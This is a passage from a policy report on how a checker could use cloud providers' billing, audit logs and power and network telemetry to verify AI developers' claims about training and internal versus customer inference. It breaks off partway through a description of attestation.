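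An electricity company's meter readings also limit how many chips a site could be running. By Epoch AI's figures, an Nvidia GB200 chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts at full load, including its share of the surrounding computer equipment. Cooling and other building systems bring the site's total to between 1.1 and 1.7 times what the computer equipment uses. A site drawing 100 megawatts could therefore be running between about 28,000 and 43,000 of these chips at full load. The reading would not show what the chips were doing, and a site with its own generators would draw less from the grid.

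A fall in power use need not mean that a job has stopped. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reported that OpenAI had promised to reduce its data centres' power use when demand on the grid is high. A checker would need the dates of those reductions before drawing conclusions from a fall in power use.

OpenAI also promised to publish construction plans before it builds, to give annual updates during construction, and to stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials, apart from narrow protections for matters such as security and trade secrets. Builders and officials could then help a checker find new sites, but older and smaller ones would be harder to find. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses Epoch AI's data, shows 76 operating sites and 20 under construction, and AIAIAI.FYI warns that these are only some of the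 largest.

Google, Meta and SpaceX run some data centres for their own AI work. A checker could use outside evidence like this to test a company's statement about the size of such a site or whether it was switched off, but would need access to the company's own records to test a statement about internal use.

### Whether the provider is independent

Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, and a finding that embarrassed Anthropic could reduce the value of their shares. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon about $5 billion under one signed in April. The agreements limit Google to 14.99% of the company and Amazon to 12%, though each can waive its own limit. Google has also offered up to $20 billion in further financing, and Amazon up to $15 billion. Amazon's financing would come in stages as Anthropic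 meets targets for computing capacity, so Amazon has a reason to record that capacity carefully.

The providers also earn money when Anthropic's models sell well. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in shared revenue in 2025, or 8% of its total revenue.

Chip suppliers also have financial ties to AI developers. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which would buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips. AMD has also promised OpenAI up to 160 million AMD shares, which OpenAI receives as it deploys AMD's chips. AMD therefore has to track those deployments, and if it overcounted them, it would give away shares too early.

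The most detailed public evidence on these relationships is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. The staff used the agency's power to demand information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the providers had significant equity in the developers and some rights to a share of their revenue. To varying degrees, the providers also had rights to be consulted or to receive exclusive or preferential treatment. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff called "circular spending".

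The FTC staff also found that some cloud providers could see far more than an AI developer's invoices. More than one had access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with the right to test or sell it. One planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. At least one received customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one partnership let the companies place engineers on each other's teams.

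Some of this access would let a provider give better evidence. If it knew both how many hours a developer rented and how much the developer sold, it could roughly estimate how much computing went to customers. But a provider whose own engineers can run an unreleased model is also partly responsible for how people use it. If the developer states that only a small team has access, the checker has to ask whether the provider's staff have access too.

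The FTC's evidence runs only to September 2024, so it predates many of the current contracts. The staff also anonymised much of it, so a checker often cannot tell which provider had which right. The checker should read the current agreements instead of assuming the same terms still apply.

A provider that depends heavily on one customer has a reason to protect it, even without owning shares in it. AIStockWire attributes all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion in AI computing contracts to OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI accounted for about 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. But a provider has less to fear from upsetting a customer it can easily replace. One provider told the FTC that it could rent the same machines to others or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

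The contract also affects how much a provider risks by cooperating. Anthropic can end its SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in January and March 2027. It can end its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the provider commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. SpaceX could therefore lose billions of dollars a month by displeasing Anthropic, while the minimum payments Amazon receives would be safe as long as it shared the records lawfully and within its contract.

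Competition can give a provider the opposite incentive. SpaceX, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have AI products that compete with Anthropic's, and Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could learn about its business and use that knowledge against it. Anthropic may therefore resist giving them a larger role in any check. SpaceX has little commercial reason to make Anthropic look better than it is, apart from keeping it as a customer, so records from SpaceX that support Anthropic's statement are fairly convincing. If they contradict the statement, the checker should look at the underlying data before accepting SpaceX's interpretation. Google is both a rival and a large shareholder, so its overall interest is hard to predict.

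Falsifying an invoice would be risky for a provider, whatever its interests. Suppose Amazon wanted to hide 10,000 accelerators that Anthropic was using. If it left them off the bill, its revenue would no longer match its logs of assigned machines, and Anthropic's costs would have to change too. Auditors at either company might notice, and Amazon would risk a fraud case to protect a customer's reputation. Smaller amounts are less likely to be caught, because auditors concentrate on errors large enough to matter to investors. At $2 an hour each, 10,000 H100s cost about $44 million a quarter, which auditors might overlook.

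A provider friendly to the developer has easier ways to help it than falsifying accounts. It could interpret the request narrowly, take months to answer, leave out the telemetry or send a summary instead of the original logs. The checker should therefore trust such a provider's billing totals more than its explanations, and ask for complete exports straight from its systems. Records of the same machines from someone with different interests, such as the company that operates the building at Abilene, would also help.

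## What the billing, provisioning and monitoring records contain

The large cloud providers give customers a detailed bill and a log of changes to their accounts, and publish guides to both. They publish much less about the measurements they keep for their own use. Those measurements contain most of the evidence of what a developer's machines were doing, so a checker has to ask for them specifically.

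### Billing records

Cloud providers back each invoice with a usage file that itemizes the charges. A typical line in AWS's *Line item details* gives the customer's account, the type of machine, its location, the amount of use, and the start and end times. Oracle's *Cost Reports* describes a file with one row per resource per hour, so a machine that runs for 30 days fills 720 rows. Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export* also describes an hourly file. Microsoft gives daily figures for its cloud, Azure, and invoices customers monthly, quarterly or for another agreed period. A checker could therefore use Oracle's file to find the hour when a developer gave up a machine, but Azure's would show only the day.

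Azure's file could also help a checker decide whom to interview, because it includes the customer's department and the account owner's email address, according to Microsoft's *Enterprise Agreement cost and usage details file schema*.

None of these standard fields identifies the AI model on a machine. Google's file comes closest, because customers who manage their jobs through Google Kubernetes Engine can choose to show each job's name on the bill. But the developer picks that name, so it is still a self-report.

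Providers also correct bills after issuing them. AWS may update a finished report if it later gives the customer a credit or refund. Oracle leaves the original row in place and adds a new one that refers to it. Google gives each adjustment a type, such as a usage correction, a price correction or a goodwill credit. A checker adding up accelerator-hours should apply the usage corrections and ignore the goodwill credits, which change the cost but not the amount of use.

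Billed hours can also be lower than the hours a provider assigned. For example, Oracle does not charge for broken machines in dedicated pools of accelerators. It also produces no cost reports for accounts it does not meter. If a developer pays a fixed price for a whole site, the checker should ask early whether a usage file exists.

Payment dates can also mislead the checker about when a developer used the hardware. AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing* explains that customers pay up front for Capacity Blocks, which reserve accelerators for set dates. If a developer buys a block in February for use in March, the payment is on February's bill and the usage is on March's. The reservation's ID is on both, so the checker can match them.

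### What an invoice for reserved capacity leaves out

Customers pay for reserved capacity even when it sits idle. In an example from Microsoft's *Azure Purchasing Models*, a customer that commits to ten machines pays for all ten every hour until the commitment ends. CoreWeave earned nearly all its 2024 revenue from multi-year contracts of this kind.

The developer in the earlier example reserves 10,000 accelerators, or 7.2 million accelerator-hours over a 30-day month. The table shows three ways it could spend the month and what AWS's billing system would record under the rules in AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*.

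| What the developer does | Hours billed | Hours marked "used" | Hours the chips are working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a model on every machine, day and night | 7.2 million | 7.2 million | 7.2 million |
| Starts every machine but gives it work only a tenth of the time | 7.2 million | 7.2 million | 0.72 million |
| Starts half the machines and keeps those busy | 7.2 million | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |

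A developer that reserves machines for a month pays for the same number of hours whether it keeps them busy, leaves them nearly idle or never starts half of them. AWS's usage file would show that half never started, because it separates used from unused reservations. But AWS counts a machine as used once the customer has launched it, even if it then sits idle all month. Only telemetry could distinguish the busy month from the nearly idle one.

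The usage file is easy to misread. AWS lists the total reserved capacity as well as its used and unused parts, so a checker who adds up all three will count every machine twice. AWS also puts the charge for cancelling a reservation under the code it otherwise uses for idle machines, so a checker could mistake a cancelled reservation for unused capacity.

Counting only the billing lines that carry a charge can miss machines. Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation* describes a customer with ten reserved machines, six of them running. Microsoft charges the same rate for all ten, but a separate discount plan can reduce the charge for two of them to zero, so this method would count only eight. On AWS, the lines for used and unused time in a Capacity Block normally carry no charge, so a checker should ask for every line, including those with no charge.

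A checker who knows only how much a developer paid needs the hourly price to calculate how many accelerator-hours it bought. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed an Nvidia B200 in Dallas at $10.582 an hour, ahead of a price update due in October 2026. At that rate, $76.2 million buys 7.2 million accelerator-hours. A developer that had negotiated half the price would get 14.4 million hours for the same money, and a checker using the list price would miss half of them. Large customers' prices are usually confidential, so the checker should ask for the number of hours as well as the payments.

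A sudden rise in pay-as-you-go hours is better evidence of activity than a large reservation. If a developer has reserved 10 Azure machines and runs 15, Microsoft bills the other five at the pay-as-you-go rate. The developer can stop paying for those five by shutting them down, so it has a reason not to leave them idle.

### Provisioning records

Provisioning logs record changes to an account, such as an employee starting a machine or giving a colleague access. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes audit logs as a way to answer "who did what, where, and when?" Google also keeps a log of changes its own systems make, such as adding machines when demand rises. A checker needs both kinds of log, because a checker who looked only at employees' actions would miss those machines.

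Customers have little control over these basic logs. Google's customers cannot switch them off. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* says that Azure creates the entries automatically and customers cannot change or delete them. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* calls the AWS equivalent "immutable". Oracle's *Overview of Audit* says that Oracle automatically logs the instructions customers send to its services, including the time, source, target and action.

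These logs mostly leave out what happens inside a running machine. If an engineer replaces one model with another on a machine the developer already has, the basic log normally won't record it. More detailed logs could record which stored file the machine read, and the file's name might identify the model. But Google and Microsoft leave most such logs off until the customer turns them on, and AWS's standard history excludes them. Oracle's audit service covers changes to a storage area but not to the individual files in it.

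AWS and Azure keep logs for only 90 days. Google Cloud keeps its basic logs for 400 days, and Oracle's *Audit Log Retention Period* gives a period of 365 days. Customers cannot change the Google Cloud or Oracle period, but they can export copies to keep for longer.

A short history is especially misleading for machines that run for a long time. Suppose a developer starts 1,000 machines on 1 January and leaves them running. A checker who downloads AWS's history on 15 May will get entries going back only to mid-February. Those entries may not show the machines, because nobody has started or stopped one since then. The checker therefore also needs a list of the machines that were already running when the log begins.

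### Records the provider keeps for itself

The usage files and activity logs described so far are mainly for the customer. The developer can usually download them, decide which accounts to include and choose what to pass on. A provider also keeps records it needs to run its own business, whether or not customers ask for them.

Heim and colleagues sort the technical data by how close it is to the customer's work. Providers already record power use and network traffic between machines because they need this data for maintenance. Some also collect data from inside the machines, such as how busy each chip is and how fast it moves data to and from memory.

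Provider-held records are stronger evidence than the developer's own because the developer does not choose what goes into them and cannot delete them. They also show more directly how much the machines were used. A developer's activity log might show that it started 1,000 machines in January, while the provider's power readings could show that the machines did almost nothing until March.

The developer can still influence what the instruments measure. Heim and colleagues expect that customers could change their computing jobs to defeat some kinds of monitoring, though this would probably reduce performance. For instance, a developer could run pointless calculations so that idle machines looked busy. A checker could then mistake accurate power readings for a sign of useful work.

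These records are also much less well documented. Heim and colleagues found that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use. They reason that accurate billing and maintenance would be impossible without internal records. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, large and small providers also told them that they often collect such technical data to understand customers' jobs and improve their services. This is good evidence that the data exist, but not that a particular provider has kept a specific measurement for a specific month.

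A checker therefore cannot simply ask for a file by name, and should start by asking the provider's engineers which systems they use and what each one stores. Four kinds of internal record are worth asking about:

- **Metering data** are the counts from which the provider prepares its bills. Azure's services, for example, send usage data to Microsoft's billing system, and the customer sees the processed result. If the developer switched off its own export or left out some accounts, the metering data should still cover the gap.
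- **Capacity plans** show how many machines the provider set aside for the developer, and when. They may include the developer's own requests. A request in September for 20,000 more accelerators by November would help to date a planned project.
- **Fault and repair records** show which machines were out of service. An error report from a working chip is also evidence that someone had switched the machine on, even if the customer's own logs are missing.
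- **Power and network data** show when equipment was active. The provider can take these readings from outside the machine, so they do not depend on the developer's software.

The table compares the main records. "Ask" means the answer depends on the system or the contract, so the checker should get it from the provider.

| Record | Typical fields | Time resolution | Who writes and controls it | Default retention |
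|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS usage file | Account, machine type, location, amount, cost | Start and end time on each line | AWS writes and may update it; the customer decides whether to include machine IDs | Ask |
| Microsoft usage file for Azure | Department, account owner, subscription, quantity, price | Daily | Microsoft writes it | Ask |
| Google Cloud usage file | Project, product, location, amount, cost, labels | Hourly | Google writes it; the customer writes the labels and can switch off the export | The customer decides |
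| Oracle usage file | Account, resource ID, region, quantity, price, tags | Hourly | Oracle writes and stores it, and adds corrections as new rows | 1 year |
| AWS event history | Creation, change or deletion of machines and user accounts | Each event | AWS writes it; the customer cannot alter it | 90 days |
| Microsoft activity log for Azure | Operation, machine or other resource, who started it | Each event | Microsoft's systems write it; the customer cannot alter or delete it | 90 days |
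| Google Cloud basic audit logs | Action, resource, identity and network address of the user | Each event | Google writes them; the customer cannot switch them off | 400 days |
| Oracle audit log | Time, source, target, action | Each event | Oracle writes it automatically | 365 days |
| Power and network telemetry | Power draw, traffic between machines | Ask | The provider writes it; the customer can change the job but not the reading | Ask |
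| Chip telemetry | Chip load, memory traffic | Ask | Only some providers collect it | Ask |

### How the type of rental changes the records

When a developer rents virtual machines, the provider's software runs beneath the developer's system and can measure how hard each machine is working. The provider may lose this measurement under bare metal rental, though it can still measure power and network traffic from outside. Confidential computing, which makes code and data unreadable to the provider while in use, would hide more of the machine's contents.

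Bare metal also makes provisioning records less detailed. A provider may hand over thousands of machines at once and then log no changes for months, while the developer's own scheduling software moves jobs between them every few minutes. The provider's log would show that the developer had the machines, but not that it had switched half of them from serving customers to research.

Some of the machines will also be unavailable at times during the contract. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on CoreWeave, describes a guarantee of access to perhaps 95% of the rented chips each month. If that applied to the 10,000 accelerators in the example, 500 could be out of service at once. The checker would need the fault records to know whether a drop in activity came from repairs or from the developer's decision.

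Power readings are easier to use at a site with only one customer. Almost all the power for computing goes to one developer, so even a single meter for the whole building is useful. At a shared site, someone has to divide the reading among several customers, and an error in the division could hide a large job. The billing records for a single-customer site may be worse, however, because the provider may charge for a building or an amount of power and never count accelerator-hours. The checker would then have to work out the number of machines from delivery and installation records.

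Managed services leave the most specific records. The provider usually charges by model and by the amount of text processed, so it has to meter each account's use of each model. Unlike a bill for machines, these records would let the provider directly check a statement about a named model. If a developer said its staff had stopped using a model through the service on 1 March, the provider could look for later requests to that model from the developer's accounts.

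The provider may also log each request, but Microsoft and Google leave most detailed logs of what customers do inside a service off by default. Metering data could show that an account used a model 40,000 times in a day, but the content of the requests might no longer exist. Neither metering data nor request logs cover copies of the model that the developer runs on other machines, so staff could stop using the managed service and continue using the same model on rented hardware without those records showing it.

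### How records become incomplete or misleading

Short retention is the most predictable problem. If a developer publishes a statement about January to March on 15 April, AWS's and Azure's standard logs will no longer cover the first two weeks of January. Azure's activity log is also the only place that records who created a machine, so that information is gone after 90 days unless someone has exported it.

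Customers can also leave gaps in their own copies. If a Google customer turns off the billing export and later turns it back on, the data for the period in between may be missing. AWS includes the IDs of individual machines in its usage reports only if the customer asks for them. Either gap could have an innocent explanation, and the provider's metering data may fill it.

Telemetry loses detail when the provider samples or averages it. If a group of machines draws 20% of its full power when idle and runs at full power for two hours one night, hourly figures would show the job clearly. The daily average would rise only from 20% to about 27%, which could pass for normal variation. Providers may also replace detailed readings with averages after a few weeks to save space, so a checker should ask how detailed the data were originally and how detailed they are now.

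Shared accounts make it hard to tell who did something. Google's logs normally include the email address of the person who made a change, but if 20 researchers start their jobs through the same automated account, the log will show only that account. Records spread across many accounts are harder to search completely. A search of AWS's event history covers one account in one region, so if a developer has 30 accounts and uses five regions in each, checking them all would take 150 searches, and missing one could mean missing a cluster.

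When cloud capacity is resold, one firm may hold the telemetry and another the customer's name. If a reseller's customer uses Google Cloud, Google's file gives the number of that customer's subaccount, not the reseller's main account, so a search for the main account number would not find that customer's usage.

Names and labels can change as well. If a developer renames a project after a reorganisation, its old invoices may seem unrelated to its new ones. The checker should match records by identifiers that the provider generates, such as Google's project numbers or Oracle's resource IDs. Google can also correct the descriptive details on a bill without changing the cost. Each version has an export time, so a checker who keeps every version can see what changed and when.

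### Preserving the records

The best time to arrange preservation is before the period the developer's statement will cover. The developer can set its activity logs to export continuously. Azure customers can keep exported logs for up to 12 years, AWS customers can use a "trail", which is an ongoing copy of the log, and Oracle customers can export their audit logs to storage. A developer that controls the storage can delete the files, so it is safer to send the copies to storage that the checker or another outside party controls.

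If nobody has made these arrangements, the checker should send a preservation request as soon as the developer makes its statement, without waiting to settle who may read the records. If the statement covers March, for example, AWS's and Azure's standard entries for 1 March will expire around 30 May. The provider may not be legally required to comply, but even a voluntary hold can prevent routine deletion.

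The request should give the dates and list every account, affiliate, site and type of record. It should also cover a few weeks on either side of the period, so that the checker can see what normal activity looked like. A general request for "logs" could produce only the customer's activity log. The checker should therefore list metering, capacity, fault, power and network data separately, and ask the provider to keep the most detailed version it has.

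The provider should then export the records directly from its systems and calculate a hash of each file. A hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file does. If the provider sends the hashes separately, the checker can recalculate them later and confirm that the files have not changed. AWS has a built-in version of this check for trails, which shows whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file since AWS delivered it. A hash cannot show that the original record was accurate or that the provider exported everything.

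The checker has to test for completeness separately. AWS limits each download from its event history to 200,000 events, so a busy account may need several files. Azure can produce duplicate records if a customer exports the same log at two levels of its organisation. The checker should keep the original files and remove duplicates only from a working copy. It also helps to compare the export with a record the provider prepared for another purpose, for instance by checking that the hours in the usage file match the invoice.

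The checker should also get a signed statement from a custodian, the person at the provider who is responsible for the records. In it, the custodian should identify the systems the records came from, the search that produced them, the accounts and dates they cover, and the time zone they use. The custodian should also define unclear fields, give the interval between telemetry readings, and disclose known gaps, corrections and deletions. The statement should include the hash of every file, so that nobody can later attach it to a different set of records. Its legal form matters if the records may go to court, but the checker needs the technical details either way. Without them, a month of zeros in a power log could mean that the machines were off, the sensor had failed or the provider had stopped recording.

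## Telling training, internal use and customer service apart

The checker has to work out from the records how much computing the machines did and what kind of work it was. Providers' records are fairly good evidence of the amount, and telemetry can usually reveal a large pretraining run. It is much harder to separate inference the developer runs for itself from inference it runs for customers.

### Estimating the amount of computing

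The checker can estimate the total with Heim and colleagues' formula, which multiplies the number of accelerators by peak speed, utilisation and time. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 accelerators at 40% utilisation for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, and each can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second:

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

That is twice the training threshold in ARI's proposal.

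The 40% utilisation is a guess. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, which would put the total between 1.6 and 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Measured figures are rare, and one Epoch AI analysis of training runs had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. Utilisation is usually lower in ordinary research than in a final training run. Epoch AI points out that chips wait between experiments, jobs fail and engineers stop to debug. A checker who applied 40% to a quarter's mixed research would probably overestimate the total.

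Heim and colleagues call an estimate like this theoretical. An empirical estimate replaces the guess with measurements of how heavily the chips were used, but the checker has to know what each reading means. Nvidia's standard load counter shows how much of the time a chip was doing anything, so it can read 100% while the chip runs at a tenth of its peak speed. In that case, using the reading as the utilisation would make the total ten times too high. The peak speed also depends on the number format. Many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the provider may not know which the developer used.

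Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes a second method, which starts from the model instead of the hardware. It needs the number of parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the number of tokens, which are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The usual rules of thumb are:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Inference operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

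Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, according to Sevilla, Heim and colleagues. Inference needs only a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

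By these rules, a model with 500 billion parameters and 67 trillion tokens of training data would need about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, as in the example above. Running it would take about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token. If the developer stated that its staff had used the model to process a trillion tokens in March, that use would have taken about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. On the same chips at 10% utilisation, this would require 2.8 million accelerator-hours, or about 3,700 accelerators running all month. At 20% utilisation, it would require half as many. Provisioning records could show whether the developer had enough accelerators, but not whether it used them for that work.

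Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them can make either rule's estimate several times too high. Both rules also leave out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long document, and the calculations that some training systems repeat to save memory. For a checker, the main weakness is that a bare-metal provider doesn't know the number of parameters or tokens. The developer has to supply both, so the estimate is partly a self-report.

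### What a large pretraining run looks like from outside

During pretraining, each accelerator runs part of the data through the model and then works backward to calculate how the parameters should change. The accelerators exchange their results over the network, update the parameters and start again.

The site's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model, based on published measurements, in which the cycle repeats about once a second. Calculation takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while the chips exchange results.

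*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs that keep thousands of accelerators at or near their rated power for days to months. From time to time, many of the chips go idle together, and the site's power drops within seconds towards 20–25% of its full level, then recovers just as fast. Hourly readings would miss these drops and show a high, steady load.

Power use is less regular for inference than for training because inference consists of many separate requests. Total power use rises and falls with demand, and different servers peak at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres that found about 21% spare power capacity with inference but only 3% with training, because training servers peak together.

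Generating text and training also load the chip differently. A model writes its answer one token at a time and fetches its parameters from memory at each step, so memory speed usually limits how fast it runs. *AsyncFlow* (2025), which describes a post-training system, contrasts this with updating the parameters, which is limited by how fast the chip can calculate. Heavy memory traffic with modest arithmetic therefore suggests that a model is generating text.

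Network traffic is the other main clue. A large pretraining run sends a lot of data between its own machines and little to the outside. During inference, each copy of the model can run on its own group of machines, so most of the heavy traffic stays within that group, while requests and answers keep passing in and out.

No single reading is conclusive, but all of these signs together, lasting for weeks across a large cluster, would be strong evidence of pretraining.

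### Experiments in classifying workloads

Heim and colleagues (2024) concluded that providers could probably detect large-scale pretraining and inference using data they mostly already collect. They suggested that a provider list its machines capable of frontier training, record known jobs on them, and use those recordings to set thresholds or train a classifier. The provider would then ask customers to declare what they were running, compare their declarations with the classifier's results, and investigate doubtful cases.

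The evidence at the time was limited. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But they warned that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm went to a regulator. Three studies published in 2026 tested the narrower question of whether a machine is training a model.

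In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from laptop chips to the B200. The jobs were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 other tasks, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and chip load. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate. It missed about 1% of the training runs and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other jobs as training. It was also at least 99% accurate on undisguised jobs run on chips it had not been trained on. However, the largest machines had only eight accelerators.

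Under bare metal rental, the developer controls the software that reports these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's parameters. But they tested only one chip, with models of up to 21 billion parameters, and a provider would need physical access to the power supply to install such probes.

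Kimpson and colleagues studied a meter for a whole site. In simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They had not compared their simulation of inference with measurements from real sites. The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so a provider that kept only hourly averages could not apply it to past months.

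A day has 288 five-minute periods, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that only ran inference. A checker should therefore look for a signal that lasts for hours or days. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that their method detects a regular rhythm, not training itself. Inference in large batches, such as testing a model on thousands of questions, may produce a similar rhythm.

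All three studies tested whether a developer could disguise training as other work, and some disguises lowered detection rates sharply. But disguises generally made training slower or less efficient, and classifiers improved after being trained on examples of disguised training. A checker who finds no training run should give that result less weight if the developer had a strong reason to hide one.

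None of the three studies used telemetry from a frontier developer's cluster. Their results are encouraging for pretraining, where the size and length of the job provide extra evidence, but less helpful for smaller training jobs. The studies did not test whether internal inference can be told apart from customers' inference.

### Separating customers' requests from the developer's own

To answer a request, the chips process the prompt and then generate the answer token by token. The work depends on the model and the length of the text, not on who asked. Serving software groups requests into batches, adding or removing requests at every step, so the same chips may answer an employee and a customer at the same time. No measurement of those chips could then show how much of the power each request used.

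The timing of computing use is weak evidence of whether it comes from staff or customers. Staff use might drop at night and on weekends in the city where they work, while customer use would be steadier because customers are spread around the world. But staff increasingly use agents, models that work through long tasks on their own and can run all night. A developer can also schedule internal jobs for the hours when customers are least active.

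Traffic leaving the site could also help distinguish these uses, because an answer has to reach whoever asked for it. A customer's answer normally goes out over the internet or to the customer's own cloud account. An employee's answer may go to the developer's offices over a private connection. An agent's output may never leave the site if the agent writes and tests its code there. A provider that records the size, time and destination of traffic could look for machines that generate a lot of text but send little of it to outsiders.

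The developer's network can easily obscure this pattern. Many answers may pass through a gateway, a system that checks the user's account and forwards the answer. The cloud provider would then see the same destination for every user. If another firm hosts the gateway, the checker would need that firm's records too, and encryption would still hide what the answers say. Employees working from home may also use the same public service as customers.

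The amount of traffic is also hard to interpret. If 10,000 accelerators each generate 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes of text per token, they produce only about 4 megabytes a second, not counting the formatting around each message. Copying a 500-billion-parameter model once, at two bytes per parameter, would move a terabyte, as much as almost three days of this text. Models may also generate long chains of reasoning that the developer does not send to the customer, so even customer service can produce far more text than leaves the site.

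There is little public data on what this traffic normally looks like. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way to check how data centres use AI chips. It notes that much of the traffic in and out of AI servers is unrelated to inference or training, because the same links carry remote logins, file transfers and messages that coordinate the machines. It lists the actual mix of traffic as an open research question.

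Traffic records can still test an extreme claim. If a developer said that a site only served customers, but the site generated text for a month while sending almost nothing out, the developer would have to explain why. But the records are far too imprecise to show whether internal use was 10% of inference or 20%.

The developer could make the division easier to check by running internal work on separate machines with their own network connection. The checker would still have to confirm that staff were not also using the machines reserved for customers.

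### How reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better attempts. The model generates every attempt by running inference, so inference makes up much of this training.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which generating the attempts took from about 70% to over 90% of each training step. In its own smaller tests, generation took 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% of the total time for a model learning to write code and 91% for one learning mathematics, rising above 95% when the models could write longer answers.

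The developer often generates these attempts with the same software it uses to serve customers. It may also divide the work between machines. *ReFlow* (2026) describes recent systems in which one group of machines generates attempts while another updates the model. Telemetry from the generating group would look much like ordinary inference. If each group were at a different provider, neither provider would see the whole job.

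Gholipour and colleagues describe some differences between customer service and training. Customers' requests arrive whenever customers send them, but a training program has a batch of tasks ready at the start. If the program waits for every attempt to finish before starting the next batch, the load falls as the short attempts end and a few long ones continue, then jumps when the next batch begins. Generating attempts and updating the model in parallel smooths out this pattern.

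The generating machines also need new parameters as the model changes. A full copy of a 500-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is a terabyte, and regular transfers of that size would be a strong sign of reinforcement learning. But newer systems can send much less. Gholipour and colleagues list one that sends mostly changes instead of full copies, because fewer than 2% of the parameters change at each step. They also describe a system that uses idle customer-service chips to generate attempts, so a machine could switch between serving customers and helping train a model without any change in the provisioning records.

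The table compares what a provider might see. The entries are typical patterns, and a developer's software could change most of them.

| Signal | Large pretraining run | Serving customers | Use by staff and agents | Generating text for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | High for weeks, with a dip about once a second | Rises and falls with demand | Follows working hours, unless agents run all night | Rises and falls with each batch, or steady if updates run in parallel |
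| Chip load | Heavy arithmetic | Memory speed is often the limit | Same as serving customers | Same as serving customers |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy, across the whole cluster | Mostly within the group running one copy of the model | Same as serving customers | Similar, plus new parameters after updates |
| Traffic leaving the site | Little | Answers, often through a gateway | Answers to staff; little from agents that work on site | Little |

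The developer has to specify in its statement whether generating attempts during reinforcement learning counts as training or as internal inference, because a claim about internal use could be true under one definition and false under the other. If the developer uses 20,000 accelerators for reinforcement learning and they spend 85% of their time generating attempts, the choice of definition determines how to classify the equivalent of 17,000 accelerators working full time.

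*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable for regulation as the two grow more alike. A developer that voluntarily agreed to limit "training" could likewise shift much of its effort into generating text and still appear to comply.

### What the provider cannot see

A cloud provider that rents out bare-metal servers normally cannot see which model a developer has loaded. Memory readings may suggest the model's size, but a new model can be the same size as the old one, and serving software often reserves most of a chip's memory regardless of how much the model needs. The provider also cannot identify the person or agent behind each request, because people log in to the developer's software, not the provider's. The purpose of the work appears only in the prompts, answers and surrounding code.

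Heim and colleagues found that providers could not verify details like these without direct access to the customer's code and data. A checker who needs to know which model staff used has to rely on the developer's logs or get other evidence.

### Confidential computing and signed proofs

Confidential computing hides even more, because the hardware stops the provider's own administrators from reading a customer's code and data. The provider may also lose access to some readings from inside the chip.

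The same hardware can also produce evidence, through a process called attestation:

1. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The checker uses the manufacturer's public certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.
4. The checker compares the hash with that of a software version that someone has already inspected.

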